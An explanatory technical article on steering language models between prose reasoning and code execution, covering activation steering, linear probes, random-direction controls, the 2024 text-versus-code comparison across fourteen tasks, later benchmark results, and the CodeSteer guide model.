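# Steering language models between textual and code-like reasoning

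## What it means to steer a model between text and code

Large language models can write prose, code or a mixture of both, and many problems can be solved in either prose or code. Suppose a user asks for every way to seat five guests in a row so that four rules about neighbours all hold. A model can work through the rules in sentences, eliminating arrangements one by one. It can also write a ten-line program that tries all 120 orders, which other software can run to produce the full list. Textual reasoning means solving the problem step by step in ordinary language, without running a program. Code execution means writing a program, running it outside the model and using its result.

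Textual reasoning often goes wrong on puzzles like this one, where a single slip ruins the answer, so a way to push a model towards the program would be useful. People mostly do this from outside the model, with an instruction in the prompt, advice from a second model, or extra training. These methods are all guidance, although a 2024 comparison of fourteen tasks solved in text and in code called them "steering". Activation steering instead edits the numbers inside the model while it runs. It assumes that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so that moving along it gives more of the property and moving back gives less. A code-text axis, if there is one, would be a direction with code-like processing at one end and textual processing at the other.

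No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have computed such a direction from matched text and code solutions and then shown that adding it makes a model better at logic or optimisation problems. Several experiments come close in different ways, but how close depends on what "code mode" means and which claim about the axis is being considered.

### Three things called code mode

The phrase covers at least three situations, and evidence about one need not carry over to another.

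- The output contains code. A model that answers a riddle with a Python function is in code mode in this sense, even if nobody runs the function and even if the function is wrong.
- A program runs. An interpreter outside the model executes the code and hands back the result, so the searching and the arithmetic no longer depend on the model. Most of the advantage on the seating puzzle comes from here.
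- The reasoning has the organisation of a program or a proof while the output stays prose. The model might name its variables, split the problem into cases and apply one rule per step, all in English.

The last of these is the hardest to identify, since the text may look much like any other explanation. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) studies it by pairing a step-by-step natural-language explanation of each derivation with a version written as rule applications or logical clauses, and comparing the model's internal states on the two. Code-like reasoning is the general term for reasoning in code or formal symbols, whether or not any code is run.

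Mixing these up leads to bad inferences. If a steered model writes more programs and gets more answers right, the whole gain could come from the interpreter. Without an interpreter, the same steering could easily lower its accuracy, because the model would have to predict the output of its own program.

### What there is to edit

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

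Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays until a later layer removes it. Steering is possible because a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through the layers becomes one more term in the sum, which every later layer receives.

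The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole input. Experimenters often take hidden states from that position.

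### Making a direction and adding it

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" hidden states from the "Love" hidden states at a chosen layer, scaled the difference, and added it to the model's hidden states while it continued a new prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the most effective layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions with wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

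One pair of prompts is a thin basis for a direction, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Later work usually averages over many examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the common recipe, known as contrastive activation addition or difference-in-means steering: take the average hidden state on one dataset and subtract the average on a contrasting one. For text and code that gives

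v = mean(code states) − mean(text states)

and steering replaces a hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards code and a negative α towards text.

Suppose each state has only two numbers. At some layer, two code examples produce the states (4, 1) and (6, 1), and two text examples produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The code average is (5, 1) and the text average is (1, 2), so v = (4, −1). Steering the text state (1, 1) with α = 0.5 adds half of v, which is (2, −0.5), and moves the state to (3, 0.5). The later layers then use this new state as their input.

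The recipe defines code only by its examples. If the code examples were also longer, or came from a different website, v points partly towards length or that website. Such a difference in wording, layout or data source is a format confound. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns about this problem.

### Reading a hidden state

A linear probe is a classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy example, v can supply the weights. The code state (4, 1) scores 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, and the other code state scores 23. The text states score 3 and 1, so any threshold between 3 and 15 separates the two groups.

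Many studies report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn code state scores higher than a randomly drawn text state, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The code state scores higher in all four code-text pairs above, so the AUC is 1. Adding a text state at (4, 0), which scores 16, puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order and lowers the AUC to about 0.83.

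When each state has thousands of numbers and there are few examples, a probe can separate the examples by luck, so it needs to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. Even then, the probe only measures the state. The steered state (3, 0.5) scores 11.5, just past the midpoint between the average code score of 19 and the average text score of 2, so a probe with its threshold at that midpoint would now label it "code". This label follows from the arithmetic, and nobody has yet looked at what the model writes.

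### Angle and length

Adding v to a state turns the state towards v and usually changes its length. In the example, the state goes from (1, 1), which is 59 degrees from v and 1.4 units long, to (3, 0.5), which is about 23 degrees from v and 3.0 units long.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects by training probes on full hidden states, on states rescaled to length one, and on length alone. They tested seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on the rescaled states worked nearly as well as probes on the full states, and probes on length alone did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts lies mostly in the angle.

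The length of the states still matters for keeping the model coherent. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned states strongly towards a concept and held their length fixed, the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Letting the states grow by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of roughly 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. They steered at a single layer in each model, and none of their concepts was code, so it is a reasonable guess that a code-text direction would behave the same way, but they did not test it.

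In practice, therefore, α means little by itself. The state (10, 10) points the same way as (1, 1) but is ten times as long, and the same push of half v turns it only from 59 degrees to 52. Typical hidden-state lengths differ between layers and models, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports each push as a fraction of the typical length at that layer, which makes strengths easier to compare.

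### Would any push have done it?

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so the standard check is a random-direction control, which repeats the experiment with random vectors of the same length as v. In the toy example, (1, 4) has the same length as v. Adding half of it to (1, 1) gives (1.5, 3), whose code score is still 3 because (1, 4) is perpendicular to v. In two dimensions, a perpendicular vector has to be chosen deliberately, but in thousands of dimensions nearly every random vector is close to perpendicular to v. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and its chosen direction in the model Qwen3-4B, where a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction.

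Raj steered four models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Over 109 chosen settings, the real vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control, though, since they mostly miss the directions the model uses. Raj added two tougher controls. One kept the same examples and procedure but randomly swapped the labels within pairs before averaging. The other used random vectors, scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Both also had effects near zero. For text and code, none of these controls would separate reasoning from layout. Swapping labels removes both differences, so a vector that captured only indentation and brackets could pass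 all three.

### Four claims about an axis

"There is a code-text axis" can mean any of the following:

1. A probe can tell the two modes apart in hidden states.
2. Pushing hidden states along the direction changes the model's behaviour, for instance by making it write more programs.
3. Random directions of the same size do not have that effect.
4. The change improves the answers.

Reading a property from a model's activations and steering it need separate evidence, because a property can be easy to read but hard to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports this for failures of medical language models. It also cites a similar gap in tool-calling agents, where a probe reached an AUC of 99% but the model still failed to act. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse. Its vectors made a model perform a given task with over 90%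 accuracy, but gave incoherent words when the researchers passed them through the model's own output step. This test is narrower than a trained probe, but it shows that steering doesn't require a direction that can be read as words.

A neighbouring topic, the choice between English and Chinese, shows how far apart changing behaviour and improving answers can be. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the main directions along which hidden states vary (principal component analysis, a different recipe from difference-in-means) and kept the one that best separated the two languages. In the model Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing along it at one layer made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. A random push of the same size reached 2.7%. So far this is about as clean as such results get. Then Srivastav gave the model 200 school-level science questions:

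| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate push | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong push | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering succeeds completely if judged by language alone, but it produced no usable answers. Much of the loss under moderate steering came from broken formatting, since 92.5% of the 174 responses with a valid final answer were correct. That figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy if the questions that led to broken formatting were also the harder ones. Nothing performed better than the unsteered model.

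Writing a program can make a model better at seating guests, whereas nobody expects answering in Chinese to make it better at science. Damage from the edit itself would still count against that gain. Raj chose settings meant to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three general benchmarks, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points on average. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test used only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually. The result is relevant because arithmetic word problems are much closer to logic and optimisation than refusal or flattery is. In the expanded 2025 version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the researchers wrote that they had not examined how their method affects reasoning.

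Steering should be compared with prompting as well as with an unsteered model, because a user who wants code can ask for it. In Srivastav's experiments on switching Qwen 3.5-2B's output from English to Chinese, a plain request worked 83% of the time, steering 90%, and both together 95%.

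## Fourteen tasks solved in text and in code

A model asked for code may write a program that does worse than a plain text answer would have. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They compared ten ways of getting a model to answer in text, code or a mixture, using fourteen tasks that a program can in principle solve. All ten methods guided the model without editing its hidden states. The models are now old and the scores are out of date, but a steering vector for code could also lead a model to write programs that do worse than text answers.

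The tasks included multiplying whole numbers, counting the letters in a word, solving logic puzzles, answering date questions and making plans for robots. Each task had more than 300 trials. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. The strongest, o1-preview, was tested only on five tasks on which it still did badly.

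Seven of the ten methods already existed. In four of them, the researchers gave the model the question alone, told it to use only text, told it to use only code, or asked it to analyse the question step by step and then write code. Two more added the standard prompt of AutoGen, a framework for building systems out of several models, either before the question or as background instructions. The seventh was OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run Python while answering and read the result.

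In the text-only condition no program ran. In the code-only condition the researchers pulled the program out of the answer and ran it once, with a limit of 30 seconds, and the model got no chance to fix it. These are some of GPT-4o's success rates:

| Task | Text only, no tools (%) | Code only, program run once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38 | 100 |
| Counting letters | 71 | 100 |
| Planning a robot's path | 44 | 71 |
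| Game 24 (combine the given numbers to make 24) | 23 | 5 |
| BoxLift (assign lifters to heavy boxes) | 57 | 30 |
| Date Understanding | 88 | 64 |
| Logical Deduction (order objects from clues) | 91 | 79 |

Code scored higher on five of the fourteen tasks and text on nine. Several of the margins are too small to trust, because with 300 trials a score near 50% is uncertain by about six points either way. The comparison on Blocksworld, a task about restacking blocks, hardly counts, because GPT-4o answered in text in 93% of the "code-only" trials and all its correct answers came from those text answers.

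### Programs that only restate a guess

The Game 24 result is odd, since the puzzle could have been designed for a program. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing brackets, which makes 7,680 combinations, and a computer gets through them in a moment. Chen and colleagues printed two programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. In outline they look like this:

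```python
# Program 1 searches
for nums in permutations([1, 3, 4, 6]):
    for ops in product("+-*/", repeat=3):
        ...  # build the expression, stop if it equals 24

# Program 2 evaluates one guess
a, b, c, d = 1, 3, 4, 6
print((d - a) * (c - b))
```

The model wrote the first program when the prompt did not require code, and the second when it did. Before writing the second, it tried a few combinations in prose and settled on (6 − 1) × (4 − 3), which the program then evaluated to 5. A correct answer is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Both programs ran, but the model did all the reasoning for the second in text.

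The full Game 24 results show how much depends on which kind of program a model writes:

| Success rate on Game 24 (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 23 | 16 | 4 |
| Code only | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Code Interpreter | 18 | 62 | 92 |
| Code Interpreter, plus a request to use code | 63 | 83 | 6 |
| AutoGen prompt in front of the question | 88 | 13 | 91 |

With the Code Interpreter, GPT-3.5 wrote code in every trial, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Yet asking for code cut its success rate from 92% to 6%, while the same request greatly improved the other two models' results. So a steering vector on a code-text axis could look completely successful in an experiment that only counted programs, even if it made the model much worse at solving the tasks.

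Chen and colleagues give two further reasons why forcing a model to use code can work less well than letting it answer in text. One is that correct programs are hard to write for some tasks. In their BoxLift example, five lifters must raise twenty boxes in at most eight steps. GPT-4o's program went into an infinite loop, while its text answer was at least partly right. This looks like a limit of GPT-4o's programming, because o1-preview scored 86% on BoxLift with code and 56% with text, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern.

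The other reason is that the format of code constrains thought. The paper's example is a question about Jane, who quit her job on 20 March 2020. The question says that 176 days have passed since then and asks for the date one year before today. In text, GPT-4o counted forward to 12 September 2020 and answered 12 September 2019. In code, it took the actual date from the computer and subtracted 365 days, without using the 176 days. Writing in Python may well make this mistake more likely, since fetching today's date is such a common first line. But GPT-4o mistranslated the question into code, and the example doesn't show that code leaves less room for reasoning in general.

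### Larger models that wrote less code

With the Code Interpreter available, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code. It failed on mid-sized numbers, which were too hard to multiply in text but did not prompt it to write a program. It scored 84% overall, and all its errors were text answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 wrote code every time and scored 100%. On Game 24, GPT-4o wrote no code and scored 18%, while GPT-3.5 scored 92%. Chen and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that the larger model does worse.

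The effect appeared on only two of the fourteen tasks. On the other twelve, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 when both used the interpreter, usually by a wide margin.

The paper's explanation is overconfidence, meaning that larger models trust their textual reasoning too much at medium difficulty. Another of its experiments makes this less convincing. In the self-estimate method, the model rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is of solving the problem in code and in text, then uses the approach with the higher score. If confidence in text kept GPT-4o away from code, GPT-4o should have picked text more often than GPT-3.5. On Game 24 it picked text less often, in 32% of trials compared with 97% for GPT-3.5. The comparison is less clear because the prompt told the models to start with text if the two scores were close. Still, the models' confidence ratings do not match their use of the interpreter. Differences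 in how OpenAI trained each model to use the tool could explain the pattern just as well.

### Asking for both

The method with the best average in the study used both text and code. The model answered once in each, then read both answers and the program's output and wrote a final answer. To compare methods, Chen and colleagues divided each score by the best score that any method reached on that task with that model, and averaged the results. The combined method averaged 79.5 over the six models, against 77.2 for code only and 73.9 for text only.

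For this modest gain, the combined method used about 3,700 tokens per question, compared with about 700 for code alone. Letting the model revise its program once after seeing the output achieved most of the improvement, raising the code-alone score to 78.6 with about 1,300 tokens. The combination also did not improve on code alone for GPT-3.5 or o1-preview. On Game 24, it raised GPT-4o to only 33%, presumably because both of the answers it combined were usually wrong.

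The two other methods that Chen and colleagues proposed did worse on average. Adding a request for code to the interpreter averaged 74.5 across the three models with an interpreter, compared with 76.3 for the interpreter alone. The self-estimate method averaged 69.4.

### What is inherent about the limits of text

Chen and colleagues concluded from these results that textual reasoning has "inherent limitations" in mathematics, logic, optimisation and search, and that larger models and more data are unlikely to remove them. Their direct evidence was text-only multiplication, where every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to o1 eventually failed as the numbers grew longer. This shows that each model has a limit, but not whether the limit comes from textual reasoning itself or from those particular models. The failures could have at least three different causes.

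**The number of steps.** A model that must answer immediately can only do as much computation as its layers allow. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 single-digit products, plus the carrying, and two twenty-digit numbers take 400. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications with no tools and a limit of ten output tokens. The models got between 25% and 61% right, and did worse on problems with more carrying. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they were about the right size despite having wrong digits. Larger models can multiply longer numbers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but five-digit ones are beyond even frontier models.

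Models can overcome this limit by writing out the steps in text. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learned multiplication from examples, only some of which showed the working. When a tenth or a quarter of the examples showed it, accuracy stayed near zero until a later stage of reinforcement learning, then rose to about 100%. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. The table of results doesn't list tool access, so the scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove that text alone produced the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 20.6% to 42.2% in the same comparison, so more reasoning doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

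*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) gives the usual argument that errors accumulate. Each step has some chance of going wrong, so the chance that a whole chain is right falls exponentially with its length. If each step is right with probability 0.99, a chain of 100 steps is right 37% of the time. At 0.999 per step, the chance falls to 37% after about 1,000 steps. By this argument, a better model can complete much longer chains, but its chance of getting the whole chain right still falls toward zero as the chain grows.

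The argument assumes that a model never notices a mistake. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, a paper about software that checks a model's reasoning as it appears, use a simple model that drops this assumption. At each step, correct reasoning goes wrong with probability δ and faulty reasoning recovers with probability γ. In the long run, the share of time c that the reasoning spends on track has to satisfy

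c = c(1 − δ) + (1 − c)γ, so c = γ / (γ + δ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, the reasoning is on track 95% of the time however long it runs. With γ = 0, it eventually goes off track and stays there, as in the exponential argument. So a lot depends on whether models recover, which has to be measured and is not a property of text. Bhat and colleagues estimated that, without their software, an agent's recovery rate was zero for two rules they could check against its logs.

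If trying one combination in Game 24 takes 20 tokens of text, trying all 7,680 takes about 150,000. People and models therefore rely on good guesses, such as looking for factors of 24, but these can miss the solution. A program can try every combination with very little computation. In many problems, though, the number of cases grows too fast for any computer to check them all. With twenty guests instead of five, the seating puzzle has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so the program needs a cleverer method than a simple loop.

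The claim is right in a weak form. For any given answer length and any error rate above zero, some problems will be too big to solve in text but easy for a program. This doesn't establish how big a problem must be before text fails, and that size has increased a lot since 2024. Much of the increase probably came from training models to reason at length, which is not "simply" a matter of size and data. Chen and colleagues may have been right that scale alone would not be enough, but too pessimistic about text.

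### Where text stands now

Results on planning have changed the most. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition and gave them to models with no tools enabled. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234 with up to 30 minutes per task. Chen and colleagues took their Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45.

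The model's reasoning often followed a known recipe for Blocksworld, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom. This takes many steps but almost no search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes where one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks and the best planning program solved 22. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. However, they accepted any valid plan, and they write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

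However, the models received the tasks in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so their reasoning without tools may have been fairly code-like. Also, not every recent model does well without tools. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared plain models with a method that calls a planner, on four sets of PlanBench tasks. Plain Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%, level with its assisted version, but plain GPT-5.4 did much worse than its assisted version, which was perfect on three of the four sets.

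Models that reason at length can now mostly solve Game 24, though Rahman and Mishra still found large failures in June 2025. They forbade code in the prompt, and when OpenAI's o3 did not comply, they switched code off for it. o3 scored 85% on 25 easier games and 22% on 25 harder ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% and 65%. The most common mistake was declaring that a game had no solution, and models that did this once were more likely to do it again. Each prompt contained all 25 games, so part of the drop may come from the format. Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a much smaller open model, on a different set of games. It scored 95% using plain chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and no checking software. That is far above GPT-4o's 23%, but the sets of games differ, so the comparison doesn't measure progress exactly.

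Logic puzzles show the same improvement up to a certain size. ZebraLogic is a collection of puzzles that give clues for working out who lives in which house, with what pet, and so on. In tests by Bhat and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 95.5% of the puzzles using plain chain of thought and no tools, but only 79.2% of the largest ones. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports 97.9% for a 24-billion-parameter model that hands the puzzle to a symbolic solver. It gives the best plain-text result on the official leaderboard as 91.7%, from o3-mini, though the Qwen result suggests that the leaderboard was out of date. Over the whole collection, the symbolic solver now adds only a few percentage points.

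Results on harder puzzles improved within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests of general-purpose models on very hard Sudoku grids and mazes. The models answered by chain of thought with no examples to follow, which normally means without a code interpreter. In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 Sudokus and none of 200 mazes. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of 50 Sudokus and 26% of 50 mazes, so the April failures did not show that these puzzles were beyond textual reasoning. It used about 28,000 tokens per Sudoku, and six of its sixteen Sudoku failures were technical errors that produced no answer. An ordinary search program would be expected to solve all the Sudokus with very little computation.

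A model's success at arithmetic in text depends on whether it may write out its working. Without written working, multiplication still fails at a modest number of digits. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) studies how large a problem can get before a model makes its first mistake. In the Qwen2.5 family, this error-free range for multiplication grows with model size but remains limited, and carrying reduces accuracy more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Bolton and colleagues point out that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, so users rarely encounter this limit in everyday use.

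### Optimisation

The 2024 claim holds up best for optimisation. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems, such as scheduling shifts, routing vehicles and choosing sites for warehouses. The models had no solver and had to answer in a single turn of up to 64,000 tokens. A solution was feasible if it broke none of the rules, and optimal if it also came within 0.1% of the best possible value, which the researchers computed with the commercial solver Gurobi. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, found feasible solutions to 65% of the problems and optimal solutions to 30.5%.

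The average covers large differences between problem types. GPT-5.2-pro found the optimum in 90% of problems about what mix of products to make. In warehouse location, all its solutions were feasible, but neither it nor any other model found an optimum. The typical feasible answer was about 9% worse than the best in both warehouse location and vehicle routing. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models follow sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap sites and serving nearby customers, and that closing the last few per cent of the gap requires systematic search. That explanation fits the argument about search size well.

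The low feasibility scores are weaker evidence against text. In project planning, nearly every model made tasks too short in nearly every problem. A mistake this consistent across six models from three companies probably means that the models misread the instructions in the same way or that the instructions were unclear. Code would not have helped, because a program built on the same misreading would give the same wrong schedule. Models also often invented containers that were not in the problem. The only errors a solver would clearly fix are the failures to search.

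These models are from early 2026, and given the Sudoku results, their failures may not have lasted. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, is more categorical, stating that "a fundamental scale limit remains" for models that optimise without a solver. But its threshold of about 20 variables comes from experiments with GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which are older than GPT-4o.

Writing code is still not a safe choice. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 comparison, used 1,500 counting problems much like the seating puzzle, such as how many ways five of seven books can be arranged if certain ones must stand together. Eleven models, up to GPT-5.5, answered in ordinary language, and the more capable ones also answered with Python programs that the researchers could run. Stronger models did better in both conditions, but all of them still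 lost accuracy on problems with ordered arrangements or identical items, and some of the errors came from misinterpreting a rule. The 4,096-token limit on answers probably held back the models that reason at length, so the text scores may be too low.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) looked only at programs. Three frontier models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote solvers for 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances in total. Asking the models to make the search efficient added another risk of failure, so the paper recommends having them describe the problem correctly and leave the search to an existing solver. As with GPT-3.5 and Game 24, asking for a different form of program changed how well the program worked.

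## CodeSteer and other models trained to choose between text and code

No single instruction in the 2024 comparison was best on every task. Telling GPT-4o to use code improved its multiplication but made it worse at Game 24. A better method would choose text or code based on the problem and change its approach if the first attempt went badly. Models can learn to do this through training, and some can do it after seeing a couple of worked examples.

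### A small model that guides a larger one

Yongchao Chen, who led the 2024 comparison, also led a project to train such a guide. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to advise GPT-4o. The small model never solves the problem itself. In an MIT (2025) news item, Chen compared it to a trainer who may not be as good as the star athlete but can still make helpful suggestions.

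The two models work in rounds:

1. The guide reads the problem and tells GPT-4o to reason in text or to write a program.
2. GPT-4o gives a complete answer. If the answer contains a program, other software runs it for up to 30 seconds.
3. Two checkers examine the answer and report to the guide.
4. The guide reads these reports and the earlier rounds. It then either accepts the answer or writes new advice, which may switch from code to text or back.

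The loop stops after five rounds at most.

The self-answer checker prompts GPT-4o to write and run a program that tests its own answer against the problem's rules. This often works because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one. For example, a few lines of code can check a completed Sudoku.

The symbolic checker is a fixed script for catching programs that only restate a guess. It scores each program for loops, combinatorial functions, arithmetic and expressions built as strings, and warns the guide if the total is below 2. The test is crude, since a formatted print statement counts as a sign of symbolic work and a loop counts even if it does nothing useful. The guide can ignore the warning.

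### One Game 24 problem in the loop

Chen and colleagues published two programs that GPT-4o wrote for the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13. The programs came from two different prompts rather than successive rounds, but they are good examples of the kinds of program the loop has to distinguish.

Suppose the guide first prompts GPT-4o for code. GPT-4o tries some combinations in prose, chooses (3 × 8) − (13 − 5), and writes a program that evaluates it to 16. The symbolic checker finds three arithmetic operations and no loop, so it should warn that the program may be too simple. The self-answer checker should report that the expression doesn't equal 24.

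The guide can infer from both reports that code was a reasonable choice but that this program didn't search. In the next round, it prompts for a program that tries every order, operation and placement of brackets. GPT-4o's other program does this and can find 5 × 8 − 13 − 3. The checkers now report a real search and a correct answer, and the guide accepts the answer.

On 100 Game 24 problems, GPT-4o scored 17% alone, 11% when told to use code, and 93% with CodeSteer. CodeSteer's score fell to 57% without the self-answer checker and to 62% without the symbolic checker.

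### How the guide learned

The guide's training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. To create these examples, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o act as both guide and solver, with extra hints for the guide, and kept the 12,043 conversations that ended in a correct answer. Some prompts forced a switch from text to code or from code to text, so that the guide being trained would see examples of switching.

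A guide model trained only on conversations that end in a correct answer can still learn bad habits. If one conversation goes straight to code and another tries text before code, both end correctly, so the guide doesn't learn that starting with code was better. The researchers gave double weight to the last two rounds of each conversation, which matter most for the final answer.

The second stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. To build the pairs, the researchers let conversations branch, with two or three alternative pieces of advice at each point. A conversation that ended correctly in round i scored 15 − i, and one that ended incorrectly scored −i. Advice in the middle of a conversation received the average score of the branches that followed it.

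For example, advice to use code might lead to a correct answer in round 2 and a wrong one in round 3. These score 13 and −3, so the advice scores their average, 5. If advice to use text leads to wrong answers in rounds 3 and 5, it scores −4. The difference of 9 is above the required minimum of 2, so the pair teaches the guide to prefer code here. At least one score in each pair also had to be positive. Otherwise the guide could have learned to give up early, since a wrong answer in round 2 scores better than a wrong answer in round 5. This method produced 5,480 pairs.

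### Results on SymBench

The same paper introduced SymBench, a set of 37 tasks in mathematics, logic, planning, search and optimisation. It combines the 14 tasks from 2024 with 23 from an earlier collection of logic games. The guide was trained on 28 of the tasks, with the other nine held out. Each task had 100 test questions that were not used in training.

As in 2024, the scores are averages relative to the best method on each task. The token counts leave out the guide's own tokens.

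| Method | 28 seen tasks | 9 unseen tasks | All 37 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 59.3 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 566 |
| GPT-4o, always code | 71.6 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 950 |
| GPT-4o, one trained choice of text or code | 79.7 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 587 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 4,693 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 6,397 |
| OpenAI o1 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 82.7 | not available |

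CodeSteer's gain over plain GPT-4o is large by any measure, but its lead over o1 is much less solid. o1 did better on 20 of the tasks, CodeSteer did better on 15, and they tied on two. CodeSteer's unweighted average success rate is 75.2%, compared with 72.3% for o1, and nearly all of that gap comes from Sudoku, where CodeSteer scored 100% and o1 scored 0%. Without Sudoku, the averages are 74.5% and 74.3%. The models also had different tools, since o1 and R1 reasoned in text and couldn't run code. The comparison shows that a weaker model with an interpreter and a guide could match a stronger one without them, which was a useful result in early 2025.

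The guide also helped models it had not trained with. Across five tasks, the relative score rose from 29.1 to 92.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 31.0 to 59.8 for Mistral Large and from 8.6 to 42.3 for GPT-3.5. Part of the gain again came from Sudoku, where all three models went from 0% to at least 95%. Some scores fell, including Mistral Large's on a chess puzzle about placing queens, which dropped from 60% to 41%.

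### Overlap and extra computation

The guide was trained on 28 of the 37 tasks, so it may have memorised which ones need code. The nine unseen tasks provide some evidence against this, since GPT-4o gained even more on them than on the seen ones. But they come from the same two collections, and some closely resemble training tasks. For example, the unseen task Combinatorial Calculation, which requires combining numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, is nearly the same as Game 24.

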